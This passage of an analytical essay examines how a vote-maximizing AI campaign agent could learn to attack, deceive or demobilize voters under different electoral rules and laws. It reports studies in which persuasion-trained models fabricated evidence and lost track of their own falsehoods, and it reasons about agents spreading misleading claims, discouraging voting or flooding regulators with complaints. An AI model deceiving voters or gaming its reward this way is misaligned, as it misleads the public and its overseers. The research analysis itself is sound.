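A later experiment also suggests that quantity matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters, who had time to research the issues and could win cash bonuses. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Their replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters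 who had practiced against it. An agent that sends short campaign texts would lose much of this advantage.

### Did false claims do the persuading?

Hackenburg, Tappin and their colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims made by the models, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. The table shows how this share changed along with persuasion.

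| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses the replies (Llama) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Model imitates persuasive conversations (Llama) | +0.26 (may be chance) | +4.89 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o replaces the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Instruction to use made-up information replaces the one to use facts (largest Llama) | −0.73 (may be chance) | −2.51 |

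The instruction to use facts also lowered accuracy in some of the best models. Under that instruction, 62% of claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

Instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts increased the number of true claims as well as false ones. It made more than 25 claims per conversation with that instruction and fewer than ten with other instructions. At 62% accuracy, a person who hears 25 claims hears about 15 accurate ones and 10 inaccurate ones, compared with about eight and two for ten claims at 78% accuracy.

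The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition in the study. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A person would therefore hear almost seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

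The evidence suggests that the false claims were mostly a by-product of having to produce many facts. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, and among experimental conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". He explained that a model that has to produce many facts eventually runs out of good ones.

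But the experiment was a weak test of deliberate lying. The instruction to use made-up information raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points, or half a claim in a conversation with 20 claims. The measured effect on persuasion had a typical error of about half a point, so the experiment would have missed any advantage of lying unless each extra falsehood added a point or more.

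Training can preserve inaccurate claims even if they are only a by-product. If each claim adds 0.30 points whether or not it is true, removing the seven inaccurate claims from the most persuasive system would reduce its 15.9-point effect by about 2 points, so an agent with no penalty for falsehood would keep them. Its operators could recover those points by replacing the false claims with true ones, if enough relevant true claims exist. These may be easy to find for a debate about national taxes but hard to find for a city council member like Hale.

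Training the models on the most persuasive conversations made them more accurate, which complicates El and Zou's findings. This method is close to rejection fine-tuning, since both train a model to copy the most successful outputs. The difference in results may come from using real people, but many of the conversations came from GPT-4o, so the Llama models may have learned to copy a more accurate model.

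The accuracy ratings also miss part of what makes a claim misleading. Rand says in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission." A fact-checker who rated each claim separately might accept the line about Hale and school lunches.

### Stronger training, more invention

The reward model in the British experiments only chose among replies that the persuading model had drafted. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the persuading model itself, repeatedly, to make high-scoring replies more likely. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used it on three Qwen models, including the one that El and Zou trained.

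The experiment used 1,221 criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913, not elections. The AI played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict. Its reward was the increase in the juror's belief that the accused should be convicted, plus a small bonus for using the right format. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so another language model could identify claims the prosecutor had made up.

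After 100 steps of training, the 8-billion-parameter model raised a skeptical juror's belief by 86 percentage points, up from 37 before training. It also made up more than six claims per trial, up from about one. The trained models also made up more claims in two settings they had not been trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

The models' behavior also depended on whom they had to persuade. The 4-billion-parameter model made up evidence in 73% of trials with a neutral juror and in nearly all trials with a skeptical one. If voters respond as these jurors did, an agent that tries to convert an opponent's supporters will learn to make up evidence more often than one that addresses undecided voters.

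Honest methods could also earn a high reward. Logical arguments were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, as were misrepresentation, made-up evidence and pressure on the juror to change their mind. The reward didn't distinguish between them. When Wei and colleagues added penalties for dishonest strategies, instructions about acceptable ones and a few honest examples, the models misled less and kept much of their persuasiveness. This supports the view that how much a system misleads depends on how people score it.

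As training went on, the models became worse at recognizing their own made-up claims, even though these became easier to spot. The operators therefore could not have relied on asking the trained models which claims were false. Some of the false claims may also have been mistakes, so an agent could learn to mislead voters without any internal record that it was doing so.

### Arguing for candidates

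Most of this evidence is about issues or invented tasks, and people may be harder to persuade about candidates. In December 2025, *Nature* published an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which chatbots argued for candidates in real elections. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 2,306 Americans each talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election.

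Waldron reports that the chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of ads tested in 2016 and 2020. The chatbot for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

People can shift on a scale without changing their vote. In The Star's *Studies* (2025), Rand says that roughly one in 10 respondents in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States, changed how they said they would vote. Even the American figure is much larger than the one in 800 that Kalla and Broockman estimated for ordinary campaign contact close to an election. But researchers paid these respondents to have the conversation and asked about their votes right afterward. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai,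 2025) reports that about a third of the American effect remained a month later.

The chatbots were more persuasive when they talked about policy than about personality, and here too they were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Vargiu and Nai, who study political communication, report that supplying facts was one of the best predictors of success among 27 strategies. Emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were less effective.

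Chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Rand thinks this is because chatbots reproduce patterns in their training data, and online content on the right tends to be less accurate. In the United States, the more accurate chatbot was also more persuasive. This is only weak evidence against the idea that lies win votes, because the two chatbots were trying to persuade different people about different candidates.

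The experiment can't show whether an agent would learn to attack, because Lin and colleagues told the chatbots to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and didn't train them on the results. It does show that polite, factual messages can move some voters in a conversation, so an agent would have a real alternative to attacking. No participants received hostile messages for comparison.

### Rewarding action

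Winning an election also requires supporters to act, which may take different messages. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 adults in the UK talked with an AI system about either a real petition or a neutral topic. In the second of two experiments, the persuasive conversation raised the share who signed the petition by 19.7 percentage points.

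Of the eight strategies in that experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. It produced a gain of 16.2 points in signatures, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters.

The researchers found no correlation between a condition's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. They compared only 15 conditions in the first experiment and eight in the second, so a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible. Still, it would be risky to assume that a system trained to change minds is also good at turning out voters. If Marsh rewarded his agent for changing minds, it might learn to send facts to undecided voters. If he rewarded it for turnout, it might learn to ask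 supporters when and how they plan to vote, and it would have less incentive to fill its messages with doubtful facts.

Participants can sign a petition in a minute, straight after the conversation, but voting requires them to remember the message days later and perhaps to stand in line.

### Rewarding attention

El and Zou also trained their models to write social media posts about news articles, with simulated users choosing which of two posts they would like. After training with text feedback, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of these choices against posts from its untrained version. The share of its posts with numbers that weren't in the article rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, which El and Zou's abstract reports as a 188.6% increase. For example, one post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of the article's "at least 78."

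Llama also gained likes, but the share of its posts with added numbers fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. When the simulated users had only demographic details, added numbers became more common in posts from one of the four trained models and less common in posts from the other three. The same reward can therefore make one model less accurate and another more accurate, perhaps because the models behaved differently before training.

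Human campaigners were chasing attention long before AI systems were rewarded for it. Arunesh Mathur and colleagues collected more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 US campaigns and political groups during the 2020 election cycle. The typical sender used clickbait or similar pressure in 37% of its emails. In about 5%, the design deceived the reader, for example by making a new message look like part of an existing conversation. The researchers also found signs that senders tested versions of their emails against each other.

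Campaigns used most of these tricks to get people already on their mailing lists to open an email, and perhaps donate, not to change their votes. An agent that learned from opens and donations could learn the same tricks and then use them on undecided voters, who might be less forgiving.

In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking of posts to favor those that drew comments and shares from friends and family. European political parties told the company that the change rewarded negative posts, according to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal described in 2021. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from about half negative to 80% negative.

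If that estimate is right, Facebook's new score changed the party's tone without any change in its voters or candidates. But the estimate comes from the party itself, which has reason to blame Facebook for its nastiness. Polish politics may also have become more hostile for other reasons. Parties needed attention to reach voters, so a party might have kept publishing angry posts even if it knew they won no votes directly.

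### Which of these scores is closest to a vote

The score that El and Zou called a vote is one of the least like a real vote. Software simulated the voters, who had to choose between two statements about the same person and could not abstain or read a rebuttal.

| Score | Who gave it | What became more common |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated votes | Language models with personas | Populist language; added numbers with one set of voters but not the other |
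| Simulated belief | A language model playing a juror | Made-up evidence |
| Changes in opinion | Adults in the UK, through a reward model | More claims, slightly less accurate |
| Simulated likes | Language models with personas | Added numbers for Qwen but not for Llama |
| Opens and donations | People on campaign mailing lists | Clickbait, if campaigns kept what tested best |
| Comments and shares | Facebook users | Negative posts, by one party's estimate |

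Of the scores researchers have used for training, opinion change among real people is the closest to votes. Selecting replies for it lowered accuracy by only about two points, while reinforcement learning with Wei and colleagues' simulated juror increased made-up claims sixfold. This doesn't necessarily mean that real people are harder to fool, because reinforcement learning selects much more strongly than choosing among 12 replies, and the juror experiment measured fabrication differently.

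Votes depend on much besides opinions about issues. Lin and colleagues came closer by measuring voters' views of real candidates, but they didn't train a system on those views. To find out whether a vote-maximizing agent would attack, researchers would have to train a reward model on people's choices between candidates, let the agent criticize the opponent, and ask people again weeks later, after they had heard the other side. The reward model for issues needed 56,283 conversations. At $2.50 a person, the rate Hewitt and colleagues assume for ad tests, that many conversations would cost about $141,000, and long ones would cost more. A national campaign could afford to do this privately before any researcher published the result.

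## How voting systems change the payoff from attacking

Even a system trained on real votes would learn only what works under one set of election rules. Most research on attacks comes from two-candidate races, where a voter who turns against the target can only switch to the attacker or not vote. If a third candidate is running, the voter can switch to that candidate instead, and so can any of the attacker's own supporters whom the attack offends.

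Suppose the target of an attack loses 4 points and the attacker loses 1 point through backlash. Suppose also that in a three-candidate race, half of the votes the target loses and all of those the attacker loses go to the third candidate, who attacked nobody.

| | Attacker | Target | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two candidates | +3 | −3 | – |
| Three candidates | +1 | −4 | +3 |

If a positive ad would gain 2 points in either race, the attack is the better choice against one opponent but the worse choice against two.

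An agent could miss this difference if its operators scored it on the gap between its candidate and the target. The attack shifts that gap in the attacker's favor by 6 points in the first race and 5 in the second, so it looks almost as good in the second. But in the second race the attacker also loses 2 points relative to the bystander. That loss hardly matters if the bystander is polling at 5%, but it could decide the election if all three candidates are level.

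### Attacks in crowded races

Candidates seem to attack less when they have more than one serious opponent. In *Negative Advertising and Political Competition*, Gandhi, Iorio and Urban studied television ads in 343 contested US primaries for the House, the Senate and governor in 2002, 2004 and 2008. The table counts candidates as viable if they won at least 10% of the vote.

| Viable candidates | Ad airings | Contained any attack | Did nothing but attack |
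|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 291,419 | 41% | 17% |
| 3 | 232,284 | 18% | 8% |
| 4 | 45,465 | 17% | 8% |
| 5 or more | 5,672 | 12% | 0% |

Most of the drop in negativity comes between two and three candidates. Counting viable candidates by their final vote could exaggerate this drop, because a successful attack may push a rival below 10% and make a three-way race look like a two-way one. When the researchers counted every name on the ballot instead, two-candidate races were still more negative, but by about 15 percentage points rather than 23.

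Two-candidate primaries may also be more negative for other reasons, such as being closer. Among races with similar margins of victory, those with two viable candidates were only about 10% more negative. After the first attack in a three-candidate race, either of the other two candidates hit back only 21% of the time, compared with 51% for the lone opponent in a two-candidate race. This is evidence against another explanation, that candidates in crowded primaries agree to keep the peace within their party, because one attack should end such a truce.

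These figures show only how candidates behaved. *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, by Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, measured what attacks gained in the door-to-door experiment in Cava de' Tirreni, the Italian town mentioned earlier. The researchers worked with Armando Lamberti, one of two main candidates challenging the incumbent mayor. They randomly divided the town's 55 precincts into three groups. In 18, Lamberti's volunteers went door to door with a positive message, such as a promise of more dialogue with citizens. In another 18 they criticized the mayor for waste, debt and high taxes, and in the remaining 19 they did no canvassing.

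The other challenger did 3.7 points better in the precincts that heard the attack than in those that heard the positive message, with a typical error of 1.8 points. Lamberti did 0.8 points worse and the mayor 0.4 points worse, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Turnout was about the same in both groups.

The result fits the idea that a bystander benefits from an attack, but Lamberti and the mayor together lost only 1.2 points. Most of the bystander's gain must therefore have come from chance or from minor candidates, who had no part in the attack. The treatment was also mild. In a survey after the election, 35% of voters from the attack precincts thought Lamberti's campaign had been negative, compared with 23% from the positive-message precincts.

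Lamberti's weak position may explain part of the result. He finished a distant third in an election where only the top two advanced to a runoff, so voters who turned against the mayor may have chosen the challenger with the better chance. To rule this out, Galasso and colleagues asked 2,971 Italians to imagine an election in an invented town. Those who saw three candidates were told that all had similar chances. Actors played the candidates in videos, and only one challenger's video varied.

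| Challenger's video | Two candidates: challenger | Two candidates: incumbent | Three candidates: challenger | Three candidates: incumbent | Three candidates: bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 54% | 46% | 29.4% | 34.7% | 35.9% |
| Calm attack on the incumbent | 46% | 54% | 17.0% | 30.0% | 53.0% |
| Aggressive attack on the incumbent | 32.5% | 67.5% | 14.9% | 30.7% | 54.4% |

The bystander gained 17 points from the challenger's calm attack. The attack also failed in the two-candidate race, so the experiment isn't an example of an attack that works against one opponent but fails against two. It does show that backlash hurts the attacker more when offended voters have a third candidate to choose. The challenger lost 8 of his 54 points when the only other candidate was the man he had criticized, and 12 of his 29 when there was a third. As in other tests with invented candidates,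 the backlash is probably larger than it would be in a real race.

Having more candidates also weakens the case for discouraging a rival's supporters from voting. If Marsh keeps ten of Hale's supporters at home, a third candidate gains as much on Hale as Marsh does, without paying for the ads.

An agent could adapt by attacking only when the other rivals are too far behind to benefit. It could also wait for somebody else to attack the front-runner, or leave the attack to an outside group. Galasso and colleagues cite evidence that outside groups' ads cause less backlash. Without the 1-point backlash in the first example, the attacker and the bystander would each gain 2 points.

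### Ranked-choice voting

Under ranked-choice voting, voters number the candidates in order of preference. If nobody has a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the last-place candidate and transfer each of that candidate's ballots to the voter's next choice. They repeat this until somebody has a majority.

Suppose that in a ranked-choice election A has 40% of first choices, C has 35% and B has 25%. B is eliminated, and each of B's votes goes to whichever of A and C the voter ranked higher. A needs more than 40% of those votes to win. If A gets half of them, A wins by 52.5% to 47.5%. If A has offended some of B's voters by attacking B and gets only 35%, A loses by 48.75% to 51.25%.

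The attack may still look like a success in a survey. Suppose B also loses 4 points of first choices, with A and C gaining 2 each. An agent that asks people only for their first choice will see A rise from 40% to 42%. But if only 35% of B's remaining voters rank A above C, A ends up with 49.35% and still loses. To detect the lost second-choice support, the agent has to ask people to rank all the candidates.

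An agent that did this could still attack C while leaving B alone. The attack may anger C's supporters, but C reaches the final round, so their second choices are never counted. If the attack persuades 60% of B's voters to rank A above C, A wins by 55% to 45%. FairVote, a group that campaigns for ranked-choice voting, says candidates expect second choices from supporters of rivals with similar views, not from voters at the other end of the spectrum. Ranked-choice voting therefore gives an agent a reason to spare some opponents, but not all.

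Ranked-choice voting rewards candidates for being nice to their allies, but allies can also attack a third candidate together. In New York's 2025 Democratic primary for mayor, Zohran Mamdani and Brad Lander endorsed each other and asked each other's supporters for second place. A WBUR commentary (2025) presents this as evidence that the system rewards positive campaigning. *Candidates and Campaigns*, a research review by the think tank New America, describes Denise Munro Robb's study of campaign mail, which found that ranked-choice campaigns were much less negative, but that candidates who advertised as a team sometimes coordinated attacks.

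An agent could also send its attacks on B only to voters who don't support B. This would be hard with television ads but easier with private texts, provided B's supporters didn't hear about them.

Ranked ballots also create a new way to demobilize voters. A voter who ranks only one candidate has no vote in the final round if that candidate is eliminated. In the example, A's margin improves by one vote for each B voter who would have ranked C second but ranks only B, just as if that voter had stayed home. An agent working for A could therefore urge B's supporters who lean toward C to rank only B.

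Voters seem to take advice about ranking, at least from their own side. FairVote's *Voters followed Bruce Poliquin's suggestion for how to rank their ballots* examines two elections for a House seat in Maine. In 2018, 28% of all voters ranked Poliquin, the Republican, first and left the other rankings blank. The blank rankings didn't hurt him, because he reached the final round. He led the Democrat, Jared Golden, by 46.3% to 45.6% on first choices, but lost because Golden got more second choices from the 8% of voters who had ranked one of two independents first.

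These incentives also depend on the version of ranked-choice voting. *Ranked-Choice Voting From a Partisan Perspective* (Santucci, 2020) describes five versions used in US public elections from a political operative's viewpoint. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, which elects nine council members at once, a candidate needs only about a tenth of the vote to win a seat, so an agent there could offend most voters and still win.

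### Are ranked-choice campaigns more civil?

Voters in cities with ranked-choice voting tend to describe their campaigns as less negative. Todd Donovan, Caroline Tolbert and Kellen Gracey based a 2016 article on a telephone survey of 2,400 likely voters after the November 2013 local elections. Half lived in three cities with ranked-choice voting, and half in similar cities with plurality voting, where the candidate with the most votes wins. In an earlier paper on the survey, *Experiments in Election Reform*, Tolbert (2014) estimates that an otherwise average voter in a ranked-choice city had a 26% chance of calling the campaign "a lot less negative" than other recent ones, compared with 14% in a plurality city. But voters in ranked-choice cities were no more likely to remember candidates praising each other.

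The number of candidates could also explain the difference in tone between the cities. *Using Campaign Communications to Analyze Civility in Ranked Choice Voting Elections* (Kropf, 2021) reports that 35 people ran for mayor of Minneapolis in November 2013 under ranked-choice voting. Boston, Seattle and Tulsa, which used plurality voting, each had only two candidates left by then. Minneapolis might have had a milder campaign than those cities even if its voters could choose only one candidate.

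The difference was also smaller in a 2014 survey of California cities. FairVote reports that 18% of voters in ranked-choice cities found the campaign less negative than other recent ones, compared with 13% elsewhere. In 2013 the figures were 42% and 28%.

Studies of what candidates and their allies said give mixed results. Kropf counted positive and negative words in candidates' tweets from the 2013 races. Negative words made up 0.80% of the total in the ranked-choice mayoral race and 0.50% in the plurality races, the opposite of what she expected. Newspaper coverage was less negative in ranked-choice cities, but reporters and letter writers wrote it, not candidates. Counting words is also a crude way to find attacks, since a candidate who uses the word "battle" may be talking about potholes rather than an opponent.

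Reviewers disagree about what Eamon McGinn's analysis of mayoral debate transcripts shows. New America reports that he found ranked-choice debates more civil, but a later paper describes his results as generally insignificant. Jesse Clark found more negative advertising in Maine's 2018 congressional races than in similar districts elsewhere, although the difference disappeared when he compared Maine with its ten closest matches. New America concludes that ranked-choice voting probably makes local campaigns more civil, but doubts that this extends to contests between Democrats and Republicans for control of Congress.

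The best-designed study, *Ranked-Choice Voting Reduces Negative Sentiment in Politician Rhetoric* (Huet-Vaughn and Hou, 2026), uses almost 1,800 statements that candidates for mayor and city council wrote for voter guides. It compares how the statements changed in cities that adopted ranked-choice voting with how they changed in neighboring cities that didn't. A language model classified each statement as positive or negative, and rated 7.8% of those from the adopting cities as negative before the change. Ranked-choice voting lowered this share by an estimated 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.9. A second model gave a similar result.

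However, a voter-guide statement differs greatly from an attack ad. Every candidate gets the same small space, and few use it to criticize an opponent. The negative statements also included complaints about taxes and city spending, such as "San Francisco's Budget and Payroll is Out of Control!", which doesn't name a rival. Huet-Vaughn and Hou also acknowledge that the system may have attracted more cheerful candidates instead of changing how anyone campaigned.

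Candidates whose statements were negative reportedly won 7 to 9 percentage points less of the vote than others. This doesn't show that negativity cost them votes, because candidates with little chance of winning may complain more. A randomized test that asked voters to rank the candidates could settle the question, and a campaign agent could run one itself.

### Coalitions and runoffs

Proportional representation gives parties seats in line with their share of the vote. It usually produces several parties, so an attacker shares any gains with other parties. Gandhi and colleagues report that a study by Travis Ridout and Annemarie Walter found that campaigns in New Zealand became more positive after the country switched from plurality voting to a mixed proportional system in 1996. This is only one country, and other causes could explain the change, but it is in the direction the theory predicts.

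Demobilizing opponents' voters is worth less under proportional representation, especially to small parties. Among 1,000 voters, a party with 300 supporters raises its share from 30% to 31% by converting ten people. If it instead keeps ten of its opponents' voters at home, its share rises only to 30.3%. A party with 100 supporters gains just 0.1 points when ten opposing voters stay home.

Parties that expect to govern in a coalition also have reason not to attack rivals they may need after the election. If attacking a likely partner would gain a party two seats but cut the chance of a coalition deal from 80% to 50%, most party leaders would refuse to do it. A vote-maximizing agent would attack, because its score doesn't include the negotiations after election day. Coalition politics can restrain the agent only if its operators include the value of a deal in the score or forbid attacks on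 possible partners. Even then, it could still attack any party that its own side would never govern with. If the parties have already formed two rival blocs, their contest is much like a two-candidate race.

Two-round elections create different incentives in each round. Suppose the top two candidates advance, and first-round support is 40% for Hale, 27% for Marsh, and 25% for a third candidate, Ortiz, with the rest going to minor candidates. Marsh has a reason to attack Ortiz because he has to stay ahead of her, but he will need many of her voters to beat Hale in the second round.

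Ranked-choice voting creates a similar conflict, but voters rank all the candidates at once, while the attack is still fresh. A runoff gives Marsh time to repair relations with Ortiz and her supporters, and many messages lose their effect within weeks. An agent could attack Ortiz before the first round and appeal to her voters afterward. Runoffs therefore probably deter attacks less than ranked-choice voting does.

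Once only Hale and Marsh remain, no third candidate can benefit when one attacks the other. Discouraging people from voting may also become more attractive. Turnout in US runoffs is generally low, Tolbert notes, and Ortiz's supporters can no longer vote for their favorite. Marsh's agent might find it easier to persuade the Ortiz supporters who lean toward Hale that neither candidate deserves a vote than to win them over.

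### Compulsory voting

Compulsory voting removes most of the motive to keep opponents' supporters at home, but candidates still have a motive to attack, and attacks could even become more valuable. Suppose Marsh's attack makes 20 of Hale's supporters doubt her. If voting is voluntary and all 20 stay home, Marsh's margin improves by 20 votes. If they have to vote and 10 of them switch to Marsh, his margin also improves by 20, because each switch takes a vote from Hale and gives one to Marsh. If more than 10 switch, Marsh gains more than he would have under voluntary voting.

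Australia has required people to vote in federal elections since the 1920s, and about nine in ten registered voters do. Voters also have to rank every candidate for the House of Representatives, so they can't stop after their first choice the way Poliquin's supporters did in Maine. In most districts the final round is between the Labor Party and the conservative Coalition, and each wants minor parties' supporters to rank it above the other. An attack that makes the other side look worse can still win those rankings, even if it wins no first choices.

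Attack campaigns have persisted in Australia under compulsory voting. In 2016 Labor built much of its campaign on the claim that Malcolm Turnbull's government would privatize Medicare, the public health insurance system, which Turnbull denied. On election day, Labor's Queensland branch texted voters about privatization in messages that appeared to come from Medicare. In 2019 false claims that Labor planned a "death tax" spread widely on Facebook. These cases show that attacks and deception don't depend on discouraging people from voting. We can't tell from them whether compulsory voting makes either more common, because Australia differs from the United States in many other ways.

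Under compulsory voting, an agent could still try to make votes for its opponents invalid. In Australia, where voting is compulsory, about one in 20 ballots for the House doesn't count, often because the voter numbered it wrongly. A false message telling Labor supporters that they need to mark only one box would have much the same effect as keeping them at home.

### From false attacks to false praise

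These voting systems change how much a candidate gains from lying, though none of them penalizes lying itself. The effect is different for lies about an opponent than for lies candidates tell about themselves.

In the earlier example, a false claim about Hale gained Marsh 2 points at first and 1.8 after corrections, more than the 1.5 from his best honest message. If a third candidate picks up half of the votes Hale loses, the same claim gains Marsh only 1 point at first, but he still bears the whole punishment when voters find out. Under the same assumptions about corrections, his gain falls to 0.85 points, so the agent chooses the honest message.

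But suppose Marsh's claim to have brought 4,000 jobs to the city also gains 2 points at first. He doesn't share that gain with other candidates, so the claim is still worth 1.8 points, more than the honest message. Ranked-choice voting would not discourage it either, since Hale's supporters have little reason to take offense at a boast about jobs. An agent in a crowded or ranked-choice race could therefore run a friendlier campaign that is just as misleading.

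## How laws, disclosure rules and AI company policies change the payoff from deceiving

Voting systems don't penalize lying, so any direct penalty has to come from the law or from the companies whose tools a campaign uses. A rule deters lying more if someone is likely to notice the lie, the remedy comes before people vote, the penalty is large, and it falls on the people who chose the message.

To deter the agent, a penalty also has to lower its score. If a court fines Marsh $5,000 in February for a false ad he ran in October, his vote total stays the same, and the agent still counts the ad as a success. The agent won't discover the risk through testing either, because people who watch an ad in a survey don't file legal complaints.

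### What a penalty is worth in votes

Suppose Marsh's false ad improves his margin by 10 votes a day and his best honest ad by 8. Over the last 20 days of the campaign, the false ad gains 200 votes and the honest one 160. If a regulator orders the false ad off the air after *d* days and Marsh switches to the honest one, he gains

10*d* + 8(20 − *d*) = 160 + 2*d* votes.

This is more than 160 however soon the order comes, so removing the ad can't by itself make honesty the better choice. Marsh has to lose something extra for having lied. If the chance of an order is *c* and the bad publicity costs him *k* votes, the honest ad is better when

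*c*(*k* − 2*d*) > 40(1 − *c*).

The last column of the table gives the value of *k* at which the two ads are equally good.

| Chance of an order | Day of the order | Votes the publicity must cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 | 76 |
| 50% | 5 | 50 |
| 90% | 18 | about 40 |
| 90% | 5 | about 14 |

In this example, catching more lies helps more than catching them sooner. All four figures double if the false ad's lead over the honest one doubles.

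A fine reduces a campaign's votes only if the campaign pays it before election day, with money it would have spent on ads. Otherwise the operators have to deduct it from the agent's score themselves. At the earlier figure of $100 a vote, a $5,000 fine counts as 50 votes, which would be just enough to deter deception in the second row even without bad publicity.

A candidate who fears prison or losing the seat may forbid the agent to lie, no matter how many votes a lie would gain. Most laws would therefore restrain an agent through the people who run it, and would work less well on a group that can close down after the election.

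### South Australia's ban on misleading ads

South Australia has banned misleading election ads since 1985. According to the Electoral Commission of South Australia, the law covers statements of fact that are "inaccurate and misleading to a material extent". The maximum fine is A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 for an organization, and the electoral commissioner can seek the ad's withdrawal and a retraction. A court can also void the election (Farrell 2026, *South Australians have truth in political advertising laws. Why doesn't everyone else?*).

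In 2022 the state's Labor Party claimed in an ad that ambulance "ramping", in which ambulances wait outside hospitals with patients on board, was "worse than ever". Ambulances had spent 1,522 hours waiting that February, down from 2,868 the previous October. The commissioner ordered Labor to withdraw the ad and publish a retraction.

The law also covers false praise. SBS's *SA parties chided for 'misleading' claims* reports that the commissioner objected to the Liberal leader's claim that his energy policy would save households more than $300, because many of the savings would have happened anyway. Marsh's claim about 4,000 new jobs would have the same problem. But the law doesn't cover opinions, so Marsh could still call Hale a leech and a clown. He might also be able to say "Hale voted against school lunches", since a statement must be both inaccurate and misleading to break the law, and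 she did vote against the budget that paid for them. An agent in South Australia would therefore have a reason to prefer misleading claims that are technically true.

*Submission to the Inquiry into the operation of the 2024 ACT Election* (Ng, 2025) gives the fullest account of how the law works, based on 34 interviews with politicians, party officials, electoral commissioners and others. In South Australia, Labor's head office doesn't approve an ad until it has written evidence for each claim. One party said it had destroyed printed material worth hundreds of thousands of dollars because of a single word or sentence.

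These parties mainly feared bad publicity. Jay Weatherill, a former premier, said an adverse finding would be a major news story and could lose a party a day of a four-week campaign. Prosecutions have been rare, with none between the late 1990s and 2018. The law therefore seems to work mostly through *k*, the votes lost to publicity. An agent could count those votes if it kept measuring support after a ruling.

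Parties have also learned to use the law against each other. Farrell reports that complaints rose from 63 in 2010 to 122 in 2022, and removal requests from 2 to 12. Officials told Ng that parties filed many complaints to keep the other side busy. An agent could write hundreds of complaints with little effort, and if the commissioner had to examine them all, rulings on real lies would come later.

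One party official told Ng that parties campaign in federal elections and in other states in ways that would not be possible in South Australia. But the interviews are weak evidence that the law makes ads more accurate, because most of the people interviewed there support it and were giving their impressions. Campaigns can still be nasty under the law, and a former deputy commissioner called the 2022 election probably the most "spiteful" he had seen in a long time. A day before the 2026 election, Farrell knew of no reported complaints, which could mean that the parties had become more careful or that they had stopped complaining. A stronger test would compare the accuracy of the same parties' state and federal ads in South Australia, because the state law doesn't apply to federal elections.

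The Australian Capital Territory, which includes Canberra, first used a similar law at its October 2024 election. One group complained about an ad three and a half weeks before the vote but got a ruling only a day or two before it. In another case, a party ran an ad on television during the football grand final but published its retraction on social media. The territory's Labor secretary told Ng that a fine of a few thousand dollars might be a small price for a major party to pay.

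### Britain and the United States

In Britain, section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 bans false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, unless the person making them had reasonable grounds to believe them. The penalties for a winning candidate can include losing the seat.

Phil Woolas, a Labour member of Parliament, lost his seat in this way. In May 2010 he won by 103 votes after his leaflets suggested that his Liberal Democrat opponent, Elwyn Watkins, had courted extremists who advocated violence. An email from Woolas's election agent had warned that he would lose unless the campaign made white voters angry. Watkins went to court, and in November two judges voided the result and barred Woolas from Parliament for three years.

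An agent that maximized Woolas's chance of holding the seat would have had a strong reason not to use those leaflets, if it had known the risk. An agent working for his party might have decided otherwise, because Labour won the new election in January 2011 by more than 3,500 votes. Most political lies are also legal. When Woolas challenged the ruling, a higher court held that section 106 doesn't apply to political statements, because Parliament had "trusted the good sense of the electorate to discount them". Under this rule, a campaign could probably lie about Hale's voting record legally, but it could not falsely claim that she took a bribe.

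American courts give campaigns even more freedom. In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, planned a billboard accusing Steve Driehaus, an Ohio congressman, of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. The claim rested on his vote for President Obama's health care law. Driehaus complained under Ohio's law against false campaign statements, and the billboard's owner refused to put it up. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court allowed the group to challenge the law, and a lower court then struck it down.

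In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson*, also from 2014, a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law against knowingly false claims about ballot measures, partly because opponents could answer such claims themselves. But opponents can't answer a private text they never see, so this reasoning applies less well to a campaign agent's texts than to a billboard.

The Ohio case also shows that a law against lying can affect a campaign before anyone has proved a lie. If a complaint alone can stop an ad, an agent has a reason to file complaints against attack ads that are true.

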